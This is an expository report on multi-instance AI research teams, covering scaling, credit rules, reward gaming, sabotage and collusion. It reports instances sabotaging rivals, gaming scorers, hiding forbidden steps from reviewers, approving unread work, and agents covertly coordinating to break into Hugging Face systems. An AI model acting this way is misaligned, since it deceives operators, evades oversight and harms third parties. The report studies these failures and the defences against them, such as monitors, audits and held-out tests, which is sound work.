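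In a longer case study, a fresh start helped instances make a language model generate text faster. Many instances had already worked on relaxing the rules for accepting draft text. The 23rd instance to finish had started again from the original program, and it tried processing several sequences at once. This became the most valuable part of the final solution, which ran 4.58 times as fast as the simplest method. CORAL's solution ran 2.26 times as fast. Both solutions lost some accuracy.

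These comparisons do not isolate the effect of history, because SwarmResearch also has a lead and keeps competing versions of the program alive. Other evidence favors sharing. In a separate test without a lead, Virk and colleagues found that instances with access to a common history of the code did better than independent ones. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of giving their automated researchers access to each other's findings, and copying all the findings into every instance's own files worked best. Instances with a search tool looked only for things they already knew to ask about, while those with local copies could browse and find useful results by chance.

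The two studies are compatible if the effect of sharing results depends on when instances see them. Instances that already have different directions can read each other's results with less risk of converging, but an instance that has not yet chosen an approach is easily drawn to the current leading one. A team could therefore let new instances choose an approach before showing them the others' results, and show everything to instances that are refining a solution.

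A lead does not guarantee variety either. Without special instructions, the Shepherd gradually concentrated its instances on the best approach so far and usually told them exactly which ideas to try. The researchers had to forbid this to keep the ideas varied. Wen and colleagues similarly got better results from vague directions than from ready-made ideas.

### Markets for scarce experiments

Claims and forums are designed as if an instance could start work as soon as it has chosen a task. In many sciences it also needs a laboratory, a telescope or patients. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Google DeepMind proposal, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, that AI is making hypotheses almost free while tests remain expensive. Models can predict millions of crystal structures, for example, but someone still has to synthesize the materials to confirm the predictions.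 The researchers cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market.

They propose an economy in which AI systems and human scientists trade for these resources. A system would have to judge whether a hypothesis is worth the cost of testing, and revise that judgment as results come in. Contracts would set out what each party contributes to a project and receives in return. Markets for data would also put a value on negative results. This could reduce duplication directly, because a laboratory that doesn't know an experiment has failed may pay to repeat it. The proposal's aims include less redundant work and more diverse projects.

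A simple auction would not achieve those aims. Suppose a laboratory has time for two experiments. Two instances propose experiment A, worth 10, a third proposes B, worth 6, and a fourth proposes C, worth 4. If the two highest bids win, the laboratory runs A twice and gains only 10, assuming that one run settles the matter. If the laboratory sells one slot at a time and lets everyone revise their bids, a second run of A is worth nothing once the first has a slot, so B wins the second slot and the total is 16. The second market works because the bids reflect marginal contributions. It requires public bookings and some way to recognize that two proposals describe the same experiment.

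Market prices are less informative when the bidders are copies of one model. Markets are useful partly because bidders know different things, but eight high bids from copies with similar contexts may amount to one opinion, as may eight of their votes. Money, like any other credit, also has no effect unless the operator ties it to something, such as computation.

When one operator owns all the instances and the laboratory, a ranked list of experiments may work as well as a market, with less overhead. The case for trading is stronger between institutions, because each has its own goals and private knowledge and no one can assign work to all of them. Tomašev and colleagues outline the infrastructure for such an economy, but their outline is not evidence that trading would outperform a shared queue or a funding committee. A test would give each arrangement the same instances and the same limited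 supply of experiments, then compare how many experiments were duplicated and how much the teams discovered.

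## How much each additional instance adds

When sixteen instances each pick one of sixteen equal bugs at random, the first always covers a new one. The eighth adds only 0.64 of a bug on average, because an earlier instance may already have picked the same bug, and the sixteenth adds 0.38. An operator deciding whether to start more instances needs similar figures for real work, where nobody knows the number of options in advance.

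### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure is the number of distinct options the team tried, divided by the number of instances. It averages 64% for the sixteen bugs. An operator can also estimate overlap from pairs of instances before paying for a whole team. If two instances pick the same option 25% of the time, their choices are as concentrated as if they picked evenly among four options (1/0.25). In Ballestero and colleagues' naming experiment, copies that tried to differ chose from the equivalent of fewer than four equally likely answers, while people chose from the equivalent of about 25.

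Another measure is the expected number of redundant successes, which is the average number of instances that succeed minus the chance that at least one does. If n instances each succeed independently with probability q, it is

n·q − (1 − (1 − q)^n)

In Nakajima's sixteen-box problem, eight searchers who follow private clues have about 0.8 redundant successes on average. The average is about 2.7 if they all open the most-named box, and zero if a planner assigns the boxes.

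This measure misses duplicated failures. If eight searchers open the same wrong box, seven of them add nothing, but the measure records no redundancy because none of them succeeded. On very hard problems, the figure stays near zero however much the instances repeat each other. Counting distinct options instead overstates waste, because it counts every repeat attempt as wasted, even when the first was likely to fail.

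### Equal tokens or equal time

To judge whether a team is worth running, an operator has to compare its results with those of a single instance. The comparison can hold either total tokens (roughly, cost) or elapsed time equal, and which system does better can depend on that choice. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026), quoted by Clark in *Import AI 475* (2026), gives an example in which a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance.

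Suppose the single agent needs 4 million tokens and 20 hours. The team then needs 8 million tokens, or 2 million for each of its four agents, and finishes in 10 hours if all the agents run at the same speed. After 10 hours the team is ahead, since the single agent is halfway through. If the team and the single agent are each limited to 4 million tokens in total, the single agent is ahead, because the team runs out before finishing.

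Many published comparisons hold neither quantity equal. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* attributes many of the improvements from teams to the extra tokens they use, citing Anthropic's research system as an example. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, but the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests raising a single agent's reasoning effort as an alternative to a team.

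### Ord's exponent

Ord summarizes the loss in one number, λ, defined so that n agents do as much as one agent with n^λ times the tokens. Nothing is lost if λ = 1, and extra agents add nothing if λ = 0. He estimates that ten times as many agents do 3 to 5 times as much, so λ lies between about 0.48 (log₁₀ 3) and 0.70 (log₁₀ 5). The four-agent team fits this range. It did as much as a single agent that used twice as many tokens as each team member, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5.

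At λ = 0.5, the second agent adds 41% as much as the first, the fourth adds 27% and the hundredth adds 5%. The table shows what Ord's range implies for larger teams that aim to match a single agent's result.

| Agents | How many times as fast | How many times the tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 3.3 to 2 |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 11 to 4 |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 37 to 8 |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 | 123 to 16 |

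The uncertainty grows quickly with team size. Clark's account also omits the models and tasks behind the estimate. The exponent may itself change with team size, so a value measured on small teams could be too high for large ones. For the sixteen bugs, going from one instance to two corresponds to an exponent of 0.95, but going from 16 to 32 corresponds to only 0.44.

Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. It reflects duplicated work, but also time spent waiting, communicating and combining results, so a low λ does not show that better incentives would help.

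### When several short runs beat one long run

Ord's four agents were less efficient than one agent, but several agents can be more efficient than one that wastes its budget. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 queries to find the best solution to a puzzle. The models either used them all in one run or split them across two to four shorter runs that could not communicate, and only the best result counted.

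In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, it explores a tree in which some branches improve quickly at first and then hardly at all, while others start low and end high. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 variables to true or false, and two-thirds of the score depends on getting four of them right at once. The table gives the average scores of the ten model configurations and of a simple search program that also had 48 queries, all as shares of the maximum.

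| Puzzle | One run of 48 queries | Four runs of 12 queries | Simple program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HillSearch | 47.5% | 66.8% | 97% |
| TreeSearch | 68.1% | 90.1% | 96% |
| MaxSatSearch | 57.5% | 67.5% | 84% |

The four short runs did better in 27 of the 30 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. This corresponds to an exponent above 1 under Ord's formula.

In principle, splitting the budget among short runs cannot beat the best possible long run. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove this by noting that one long run could make all the queries of each short run in turn and keep the best result. In practice, the models usually settled on an early find and stayed near it. Separate runs helped because each made its own early choices. In one failed HillSearch run, a small Qwen model explored with its first six queries and spent the other 42 close to hills that were not the highest. Those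 42 queries duplicated each other much as Carlini's sixteen instances did, though they all came from one instance.

A single instance can get some of this benefit by clearing its context. Periodically replacing the Qwen model's history with a summary raised its HillSearch score from 33% to as much as 62%, compared with a best of 74% for separate runs. Its MaxSatSearch score rose from 45% to 66%, slightly above the best of 63% for separate runs. The summaries also identified unexplored regions, so the fresh context may not explain the whole gain.

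The paper also derives when splitting a budget helps. Let q(x) be the chance of success with a share x of the full budget. Then p separate runs beat one long run if

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

Suppose a run's chance of success grows with the square root of its budget, so that a quarter of the budget gives half the chance. If one long run succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of four independent quarter-budget runs succeeds 18.5% of the time. If the long run succeeds 95% of the time, at least one of the four short runs succeeds only 92.4% of the time. Splitting the budget therefore helps most on problems that a single run usually fails.

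All the puzzles were artificial, with deliberate traps, and the strongest model tested was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Using four runs raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 63% to 94% but made little difference on the other two puzzles. Current models may waste less of a long run than the models tested.

### Steps that have to wait

The square-root example assumes that even a short run has some chance of success. If the solution takes 40 queries, each depending on the one before, runs of 12 queries never reach it. Such dependencies also limit teams that never duplicate work.

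Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 hours. The table shows the shortest time a team could take to finish.

| Instances | If half their work is duplicated | If none is duplicated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 20 | 20 hours | 20 hours |

A credit rule that eliminated duplication would halve the time for five instances. With ten or more it would save no time, but the operator could get the same speed from five and save the tokens the others would have used. No reward can make an instance finish a step before its prerequisites exist, but the operator can sometimes remove the dependency by changing the task. Prove2Me does this by settling the statement of each lemma before anyone proves it.

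*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams of agents working on tasks with dependencies. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step becomes available only after agents have finished all its prerequisites. Each step tries a variation on an earlier recipe, and the variation may turn out better or worse. Chai fitted the shape of the tasks' dependency graphs to two real searches, one for a recipe for training language models and one for an image generator. In Chai's "standard swarm", a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an agent runs out of steps. Since the coordinator hands out the steps, waiting should slow such a team more than duplication does.

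Chai scores a team on the share of steps it has finished and on the best recipe it has found. Dependencies limit both scores. A step takes about 1 unit of time in the top layer and 10 in the bottom one, so a chain through all 17 layers takes about 94 units. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units to finish every step, so no team, however large, could finish the whole graph much more than 30 times as fast.

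The best recipe in a simulated graph of this size typically lies 94% of the way down, and a chain that deep takes about 84 units. Extra agents can try many variations at once near the top, where about five in six improve on the recipe they started from, but they cannot shorten the chain to the best recipe. The graphs come from only two real searches, so other kinds of work may have much shorter or longer chains.

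Experiments with language models also show that the type of task matters. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports on 180 configurations of agents that Google Research tested. Coordination improved results on tasks with parallel parts and worsened them on sequential ones. With a central coordinator, performance on financial reasoning rose by about 81%, while on sequential reasoning every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. If agents only had to wait for each other, a team would gain nothing, but it wouldn't do worse. The loss probably comes from splitting one line of reasoning among agents that then have to explain it to each other.

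An operator can tell the two kinds of loss apart by assigning every instance a different task. If the team then speeds up, duplication was slowing it down. If the project still takes as long, the cause is more likely to be dependencies or the time needed to combine results.

### Speed and ability

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that parallel agents add speed more than ability. They can solve many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam compares the gains measured in experiments on parallel agents with those assumed in studies that predict runaway self-improvement by AI. The measured gains are already far lower than the assumed gains at 100 agents, and the extrapolated curves differ by orders of magnitude at a billion. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited and that better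 ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion.

Ord draws a less skeptical conclusion. He had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because λ measures how much work a team does, while Naam asks how much harder a problem it can solve. Suppose each tenfold increase in work adds 5 points to a test score. With λ = 0.5, 100 agents do the work of 10 and score 5 points higher than one agent. A team of 10,000 does the work of 100, so it is 100 times as fast as one agent but scores only 10 points higher.

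The distinction between speed and ability is less clear when a checker can recognize a correct answer. If one attempt solves a problem 1% of the time, at least one of 500 independent attempts will solve it more than 99% of the time, so a team can reliably solve a problem that a single instance almost never solves. But if the model has no chance of finding the necessary idea, more copies do not help.

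The economics writer Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, doubts that the limits of teams matter much while models keep improving so quickly. He also notes that many people attribute OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to its large team. The proof shows that about 10,000 instances can contribute to solving a famous open problem, but not how much each instance added, because OpenAI also changed the model and the team along the way. There is also no comparable run with 100 or 1,000 instances, so nobody can tell how much of the computation went into repeated work or how much time the instances spent waiting for earlier steps. The same questions remain open for the 1,000-instance proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

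## How instances can game contribution credit

An instance games a credit rule when it raises its own credit without improving the team's result. It can do this when credit depends on what each instance seems to add, because it can change how its work looks. Gaming doesn't require intention, since training on a rule that rewards a useless behavior makes that behavior more common. Researchers have observed language models exploiting flawed scorers and sabotaging one another. The idea that instances would use extra identities or hide results to gain credit rests on theory and on simulations without language models.

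### Extra identities

Under the equal-split rule, an instance can increase its share by posing as more than one finder. Suppose two instances find the same option, worth 1, and receive 1/2 each. If one of them submits the result under two identities, there appear to be three finders, and it collects 2/3. A third identity would raise its share to 3/4. This is called false-name manipulation, and it also works against the Shapley value, which gives the same shares here.

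Instances with complementary work can gain in the same way. In the earlier example of a lemma and a theorem, each instance had a Shapley value of 5. If the second instance splits its part into two necessary steps and submits them under different identities, each of the three parts earns 3.33, so that instance receives 6.67.

In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (2005), Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues proved that no rule can meet three conditions at once: equal credit for contributors in equivalent positions, payment of the full value, and no gain from false names. When every contributor is necessary, the first two conditions require paying two contributors half each, or three contributors a third each. If one of two contributors uses two names and the operator can't tell, that contributor gets two thirds instead of half.

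Splitting into more identities can lower an instance's credit as well as raise it. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a voter whose share of the power rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when it splits into two identities but falls to 1/6 when it splits into five. An instance could therefore lose credit by splitting if it does not know how the team's result depends on each part.

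An operator who starts every instance can prevent most use of false names by giving each instance one key and accepting only results submitted with a key. Much of the research on false names studies data markets, which often lack this protection because sellers can open new accounts. But keys do not help if an instance can start subagents that earn credit separately, or if the operator credits each reported result and an instance reports one bug as three.

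### Payment rules that resist copying

In a data market, buyers pay for data that improve their predictions, and sellers can copy their data at almost no cost. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) proposes multiplying each seller's Shapley value by a factor that shrinks as the other data on sale become more similar to theirs. A seller who copies their data therefore lowers the factor applied to it.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) compare existing rules for dividing payoffs when returns diminish, as they do for coverage, in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They prove that making one copy never lowers a player's total Shapley value and can raise it. In their example, a player adds 3 when alone, an average of 2 when it joins one other player, and 1 when it joins two. Its Shapley value is 2, but if it makes a copy, the player and its copy have a combined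 value of 2.33.

An alternative is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contribution over all groups of the other players, counting every group equally. In the same example it is also 2, and it stays at 2 with one copy but falls to 1.5 with two. The player's marginal contribution to the full team falls from 1 to 0 with the first copy, because the team loses nothing when either the original or the copy leaves.

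Instances A and B have found the same option, worth 1. The next table shows their credit under these rules before and after A registers a second time.

| Rule | A and B, each before | A after | B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split or Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value with similarity penalty | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

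Only the first rule rewards A for registering twice, but the others can leave part of the value uncredited. With the similarity penalty, A and B together receive only 37% of the value even when neither has copied anything. If credit is a share of the computation budget, some of that budget goes unused.

These rules also let an instance harm its rivals. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) points out that a seller facing the similarity penalty can lower others' pay if it accepts less itself. In the table, A loses half its credit by registering twice, but B loses three quarters. Under the Banzhaf value, registering twice halves B's credit and does not reduce A's. If an operator keeps only the highest-scoring instances running, harming a rival is as useful to an instance as earning credit.

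Falconer and colleagues instead change how the market measures value. In earlier markets, data could earn credit for what it revealed about other, correlated data. Under their rule, it earns credit only for its direct effect on the prediction, and they prove that copying then brings no gain. But their proof covers regression models that are linear in their coefficients, so it doesn't apply to a team's bug fixes, which have no such coefficients.

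*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tests another design with two parties that pool images of handwritten digits. When one party added copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the other party's fell. With a different measure of the value of each group of parties, the two received equal amounts regardless of the number of copies. Falconer and colleagues object that this mechanism requires every seller to have its own prediction task.

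### Hiding results and hindering others

Marginal contribution and the sole-finder rule don't reward copying, but under both, an instance loses credit when a teammate succeeds on the same option. Suppose instance A notices a pattern that leads to two bugs, each worth 5, and has time to fix only one. If A keeps the pattern to itself, the team gets 5 and so does A. If A posts it, instance B picks one of the two bugs at random. The team then gets 7.5 on average, but A's average credit falls to 2.5 because half the time B fixes the same bug.

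A can get a similar benefit by waiting. If it posts its find just before the deadline, the others have no time to duplicate it. The operator could credit whichever instance reports a find first, but this would encourage instances to report results before checking them.

An instance can also gain credit by hiding results when the operator credits results instead of instances. Yokoo and colleagues show that crediting results removes any gain from false names, since credit no longer depends on who submits what. But suppose a result worth 1 requires a lemma and either of two proofs that build on it. One instance has the lemma and another has both proofs. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the lemma and 1/6 to each proof, so the second instance gets 1/3. If it hides one proof, the lemma and the remaining proof are both necessary, and it gets 1/2. The team then has no backup if the remaining proof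 is wrong.

Sabotage can raise credit even more. Suppose A and B would both fix a bug worth 10, and B would also fix another worth 6. The team would get 16, and A's marginal contribution would be zero. If A locks B out, the team gets only 10, but A appears to have contributed all of it, because nothing is left when the operator deletes A's work from the record to measure its contribution.

Rerunning the team without A would correct this. B would then fix both bugs, so A's contribution would be 10 − 16, or −6. In the example with the pattern, B would find nothing without A, so sharing the pattern would earn A 7.5 instead of 5. Marginal contribution therefore discourages hiding and sabotage only if the operator works out what the others would have done without A, which usually takes far more compute than deleting A's work.

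#### Sabotage without contribution credit

In the test described in the first section, three instances sabotaged each other when each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. Anthropic gave them four hours and based the setup on behavior it had seen in real use. The instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out and disguised what they were doing. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

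Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance shutting the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In some runs, instances gave up instead of escalating. The Mythos models often locked other instances out before undoing the damage and negotiating, so better behavior did not simply follow from greater ability.

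The experiment is evidence that models sometimes sabotage each other, but not that a credit rule would lead them to do so, because it did not test contribution credit. No instance received a share of a joint result, and the instructions made it impossible for all three to succeed. Under the sole-finder rule, instances can all earn credit by choosing different options, so the conflict is much milder.

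Instances can also gain credit before any work begins by helping choose how the team measures success. In some of the Mythos 5 truces, the instances agreed to hold a speed contest between their versions, and the losers gave up their assignments. While planning the contest, the instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust.

### Bonuses for variety and parallel work

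A novelty bonus rewards any difference that the operator's measure detects, which may be only new wording. If Wen and colleagues had offered a bonus for ideas in the rarer of their eleven families, an instance could have earned it by describing a self-training idea as a curriculum, another of the families. The results of the bonus for different first words, described earlier, are not clear evidence of such gaming, because the model's strategies also became more varied.

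Rewards for parallel work can encourage needless subtasks. Zhang lists this as a kind of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing what it was for) specific to teams of language models. Rewarding an agent for every successful tool call has a similar flaw, since the agent can make calls that succeed but contribute nothing. According to Zhang, two training systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, make the reward for a tool call depend on whether the whole task succeeds.

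### Exploiting the scorer

Every credit rule starts from a score for the team's work, so a better way of dividing credit does not help if that score is wrong. The best-documented examples of this problem come from Anthropic's nine automated researchers, whose task was to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgments.

On math problems, one instance told the strong model to choose the most common answer. On coding problems, the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct. Anthropic reports that an instance found it could run the program on some tests and read off the answer. Both methods produced correct answers without using the weak model, so they scored well but provided no evidence about the research question.

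Wen and colleagues had tried to rule out shortcuts. They balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that instances could not judge correctness from difficulty alone. They also collected programs from many language models to avoid relying on any one model's style. Using many models created a new shortcut. An instance worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them and which groups contained more correct ones. Instances also tried many random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, and kept those that happened to score well.

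Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task. For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues used judgments of chat responses, which were harder to game, and reserved math and coding for testing whether the methods worked on other tasks.

A later project measured how often such behavior occurs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of faults such as deception. They monitored 1,601 attempts and excluded 2.4%, or about 38, for cheating. Most of the cheating took one of three forms:

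- submitting an unchanged method again in the hope that random variation would raise its score
- building training data to imitate the test
- hiding a forbidden step, such as secret use of test data, from the automated reviewer

The first form works because the leaderboard keeps the best result. If repeated scores for one method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten scores is on average about 3 points too high. The 2.4% counts only the cheating the researchers detected, so the true rate could be higher. This cheating did not game contribution credit, because each score belonged to a method and was not divided among the instances.

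### Remedies and their costs

#### Merging results by meaning

An operator can group results with the same meaning before assigning credit. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) does this for training data. Its method links items that are similar or share a source, keeps a standard version of each group, calculates Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its contributors.

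In the simulation, eight providers each supplied 60 examples to a simple classifier. The table shows a dishonest provider's total pay as a multiple of what it would earn honestly.

| Manipulation | Shapley value | Shapley value after merging similar data | Shapley value if the operator knows who owns what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies under several identities | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies under several identities | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
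| Different data split among three identities | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Merging removed the gain from copying data but not the gain from splitting different data among identities, because the parts did not resemble each other. Preventing such splitting requires knowing who controls each identity. A fee for each identity would also help. If two instances find an option worth 1, one of them can gain 1/6 by adding a second identity and another 1/12 by adding a third, so a fee above 1/6 makes even the second unprofitable. But an instance that needs a subagent for useful work would also have to pay the fee.

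Merging can also combine results that are different. Burnat and Davidson made 40% of comparisons between different results wrongly report a match. When they split each group's value equally among identities, cheating earned 2.46 times as much credit as honesty, a larger advantage than with no merging. Splitting the value according to how many distinct items each identity had supplied cut the effect by more than half, but this works only if cheating cannot change those counts.

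The right similarity threshold depends on the material. Burnat and Davidson tried four thresholds from 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, on news texts and photographs. Only 0.90 worked for both. Higher thresholds missed near copies of texts, while 0.85 merged unrelated photographs. Burnat and Davidson made the near copies by adding small random changes to the numbers that represented each item, so the copies were easier to catch than a skillful paraphrase would be.

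A language model could compare meanings more carefully, but this takes computation. A team with 1,000 results has 499,500 pairs to compare, unless a method that uses less computation first narrows them down.

#### Scores that instances cannot change

Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers outside the instances' sandboxes and calculated scores on a separate server. An instance therefore could not edit its score or copy the answers, but it could still find a shortcut that predicted them. Unlimited submissions made gaming worse because every returned score gave the instances more information.

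Capping submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the instances planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks. However, a strict limit deprives honest instances of the feedback they need to improve.

Combining several scores can make a shortcut on one of them worthless. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean of three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. However, a real advance on only one test also earns nothing.

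#### Held-out tests

Chen and colleagues used a held-out test, which the instances never saw and received no scores from. They had the operating system block access to it and left it out of the instructions. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard scored better than the untrained model on the held-out test, which is good evidence that the gains did not come only from gaming the visible tests.

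Held-out tests take a lot of work to build and become less useful as they are reused. If the operator picks the method with the highest held-out score, that choice can also reflect luck. Chen and colleagues picked methods this way for some further experiments, so they used a separate evaluation that had played no part in the selection as the final check.

#### Delayed credit

The operator can also wait to assign credit until others have checked or used a result. MATPO and Agent Lightning use a short delay, withholding the reward for a tool call until the task is finished. A longer delay would give the operator time to discover that a reported bug was not real or that two results were the same.

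The longer credit is delayed, the harder it is to learn which action earned the reward. A useful tool call in a run that later fails for another reason earns nothing. Delay also does little to stop instances from hiding results, because an instance that kept a result secret may still be the only one known to have found it when the credit arrives.

#### Reviews and random audits

Chen and colleagues had one monitor read every method's code before it ran and reject forbidden data sources. Another monitor compared the code with the instance's written description of the method. The instances had to finish these descriptions before seeing any results, so they could not invent an explanation afterward. Any change to the code required a new approval.

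Reviewing every attempt takes extra computation, and the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Chen and colleagues' code monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AI researchers it reviewed. Zhang warns that when a model learns from the judgments of a verifier in the same model family, the two can drift together until the reward is no longer informative. Chen and colleagues did not train their AI researchers on the monitor's verdicts, which reduces that risk.

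The operator can inspect only a sample of the work, but random audits can still deter gaming if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an instance gains 5 points by gaming, but loses those 5 and another 45 if it is caught. If audits always detect gaming, the operator has to check just over 10% of the work for gaming to lose points on average. If audits detect it only half the time, the operator has to check more than 20%.

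A penalty for detected gaming works mainly through training, because an instance that is about to end has no future credit to lose. Training with the penalty can make gaming rarer, or it can favor the kinds of gaming that audits miss. The hidden steps that Chen and colleagues found show that models already sometimes conceal violations from reviewers. An operator who uses such a penalty should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure how much gaming remains.

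## When instances collude

Instances collude when they coordinate to game a credit rule, raising their joint credit at the expense of whoever set the rule, usually the operator. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from July 2026. Agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation, but they used a software package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that the agents were trying to make the test's scorer pass impossible tasks.

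*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of language models, measures collusion by how far a group's behavior departs from the team's objective. By that standard, agents that plan to collude but then work as usual have not colluded.

### When agreement helps the operator

Suppose two instances choose between options worth 1 and 0.5, and can agree in advance who takes which. The table shows their joint credit.

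| | Both take the better option | One takes each option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint credit under full credit | 2 | 1.5 |
| Joint credit under equal split | 1 | 1.5 |
| Joint credit under the sole-finder rule | 0 | 1.5 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1.5 |

Under equal split and the sole-finder rule, the instances maximize their joint credit by spreading out, which is what the operator wants. By agreeing to spread out, they also avoid the main weakness of equal split, the equilibrium in which both take the better option. Under full credit, they earn the most when both take the better option, and the operator loses 0.5. They would do the same without talking, so the loss comes from the rule, not the agreement. An operator can test any credit rule by working out what the instances would do if they pooled their credit.

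### Where agreement does harm

The table assumes the operator knows what each instance found. If credit depends on the instances' own reports, the instances can raise their joint credit without finding anything.

Suppose two instances review the same bug reports, half of which are real, and each earns a point whenever their verdicts match. If a careful reviewer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, two careful reviewers match 82% of the time. Reviewers who approve everything always match, without reading anything. Some payment rules prevent this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Under one such rule, approving everything earns 0 and careful reading earns 0.32 per report. But if both reviewers approve only the longer half of the reports, each earns 0.5 per report.

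*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is general. If reviewers can all easily observe some irrelevant feature, no rule that relies only on their reports can guarantee that honest, careful reviewing gives everyone the highest reward. The proof covers rules that work without advance knowledge of how the reviewers' information is distributed, which includes nearly all the practical ones. Unlike people, who have to settle on a feature somehow, copies of one model may pick the same one without discussion.

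#### Mutual approval

Luo and colleagues studied a game in which two agents review each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how the other did it. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting the work. After each verdict, the agents learn whether the work was correct, and each accurate verdict earns 10 points. Since the work is correct about 87% of the time, accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3.

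Copies of the open model Qwen3.6-27B never accepted unread work in the first episode, but every copy had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted unread work in 65% of all episodes. In earlier runs of the game, 98 of 100 agents using this model wrote themselves a private note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Most of the approvals were correct, but about one verdict in ten approved faulty work.

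Each agent learned separately that approval was rewarded, so mutual approval did not require a secret plan. The game also makes honest reviewing impossible, so it shows how a bad rule produces mutual approval more clearly than it shows how often reviewers would collude under a workable rule.

#### Low effort under relative pay

If pay depends on rank or on the group's average, instances can all do less without losing pay. Suppose each of ten instances earns 10 points times its output divided by the average output. Each earns 10 points whether they all produce 10 units or all produce 5. If one instance alone goes back to 10 units, it earns 18.2 points and the others fall to 9.1, but the group's total stays at 100.

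*Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004) reports this among 142 fruit pickers on a British farm. For the first half of the season, a worker's pay depended on how much they picked compared with the average in their field. The farm then switched to a fixed rate per kilogram without warning, and the average worker's productivity rose by at least 50%. Under relative pay, workers had picked less when more of their friends were in the group. The published version, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005), adds that workers held back only when they could monitor each other, which rules out pure kindness as the motive.

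Pickers hold back because picking is tiring. Instances have a similar reason to hold back only if their score falls as they use more computation or if training favors short attempts. However, GRPO also scores attempts against their group's average, so if every attempt does equally badly, none receives a penalty.

### Why copies may collude easily

The assumption behind a Nash equilibrium, that one instance can switch while the others stay put, is a strange one for copies, because they tend to reason alike and so to switch together. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium that takes this into account. Let b be the probability that another instance makes the same switch. If all instances follow strategy s, they are in a similarity-based equilibrium when, for every alternative strategy s′,

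u(s, s, …, s) ≥ u(s′, σ, …, σ), where σ = b · s′ + (1 − b) · s

Here u is the reward of the instance considering a switch, and σ describes the others, each of which switches with probability b and otherwise stays. If b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash condition. If b is 1, σ equals s′ and the condition becomes u(s, …, s) ≥ u(s′, …, s′), so exact copies must play whichever shared strategy gives them the highest reward.

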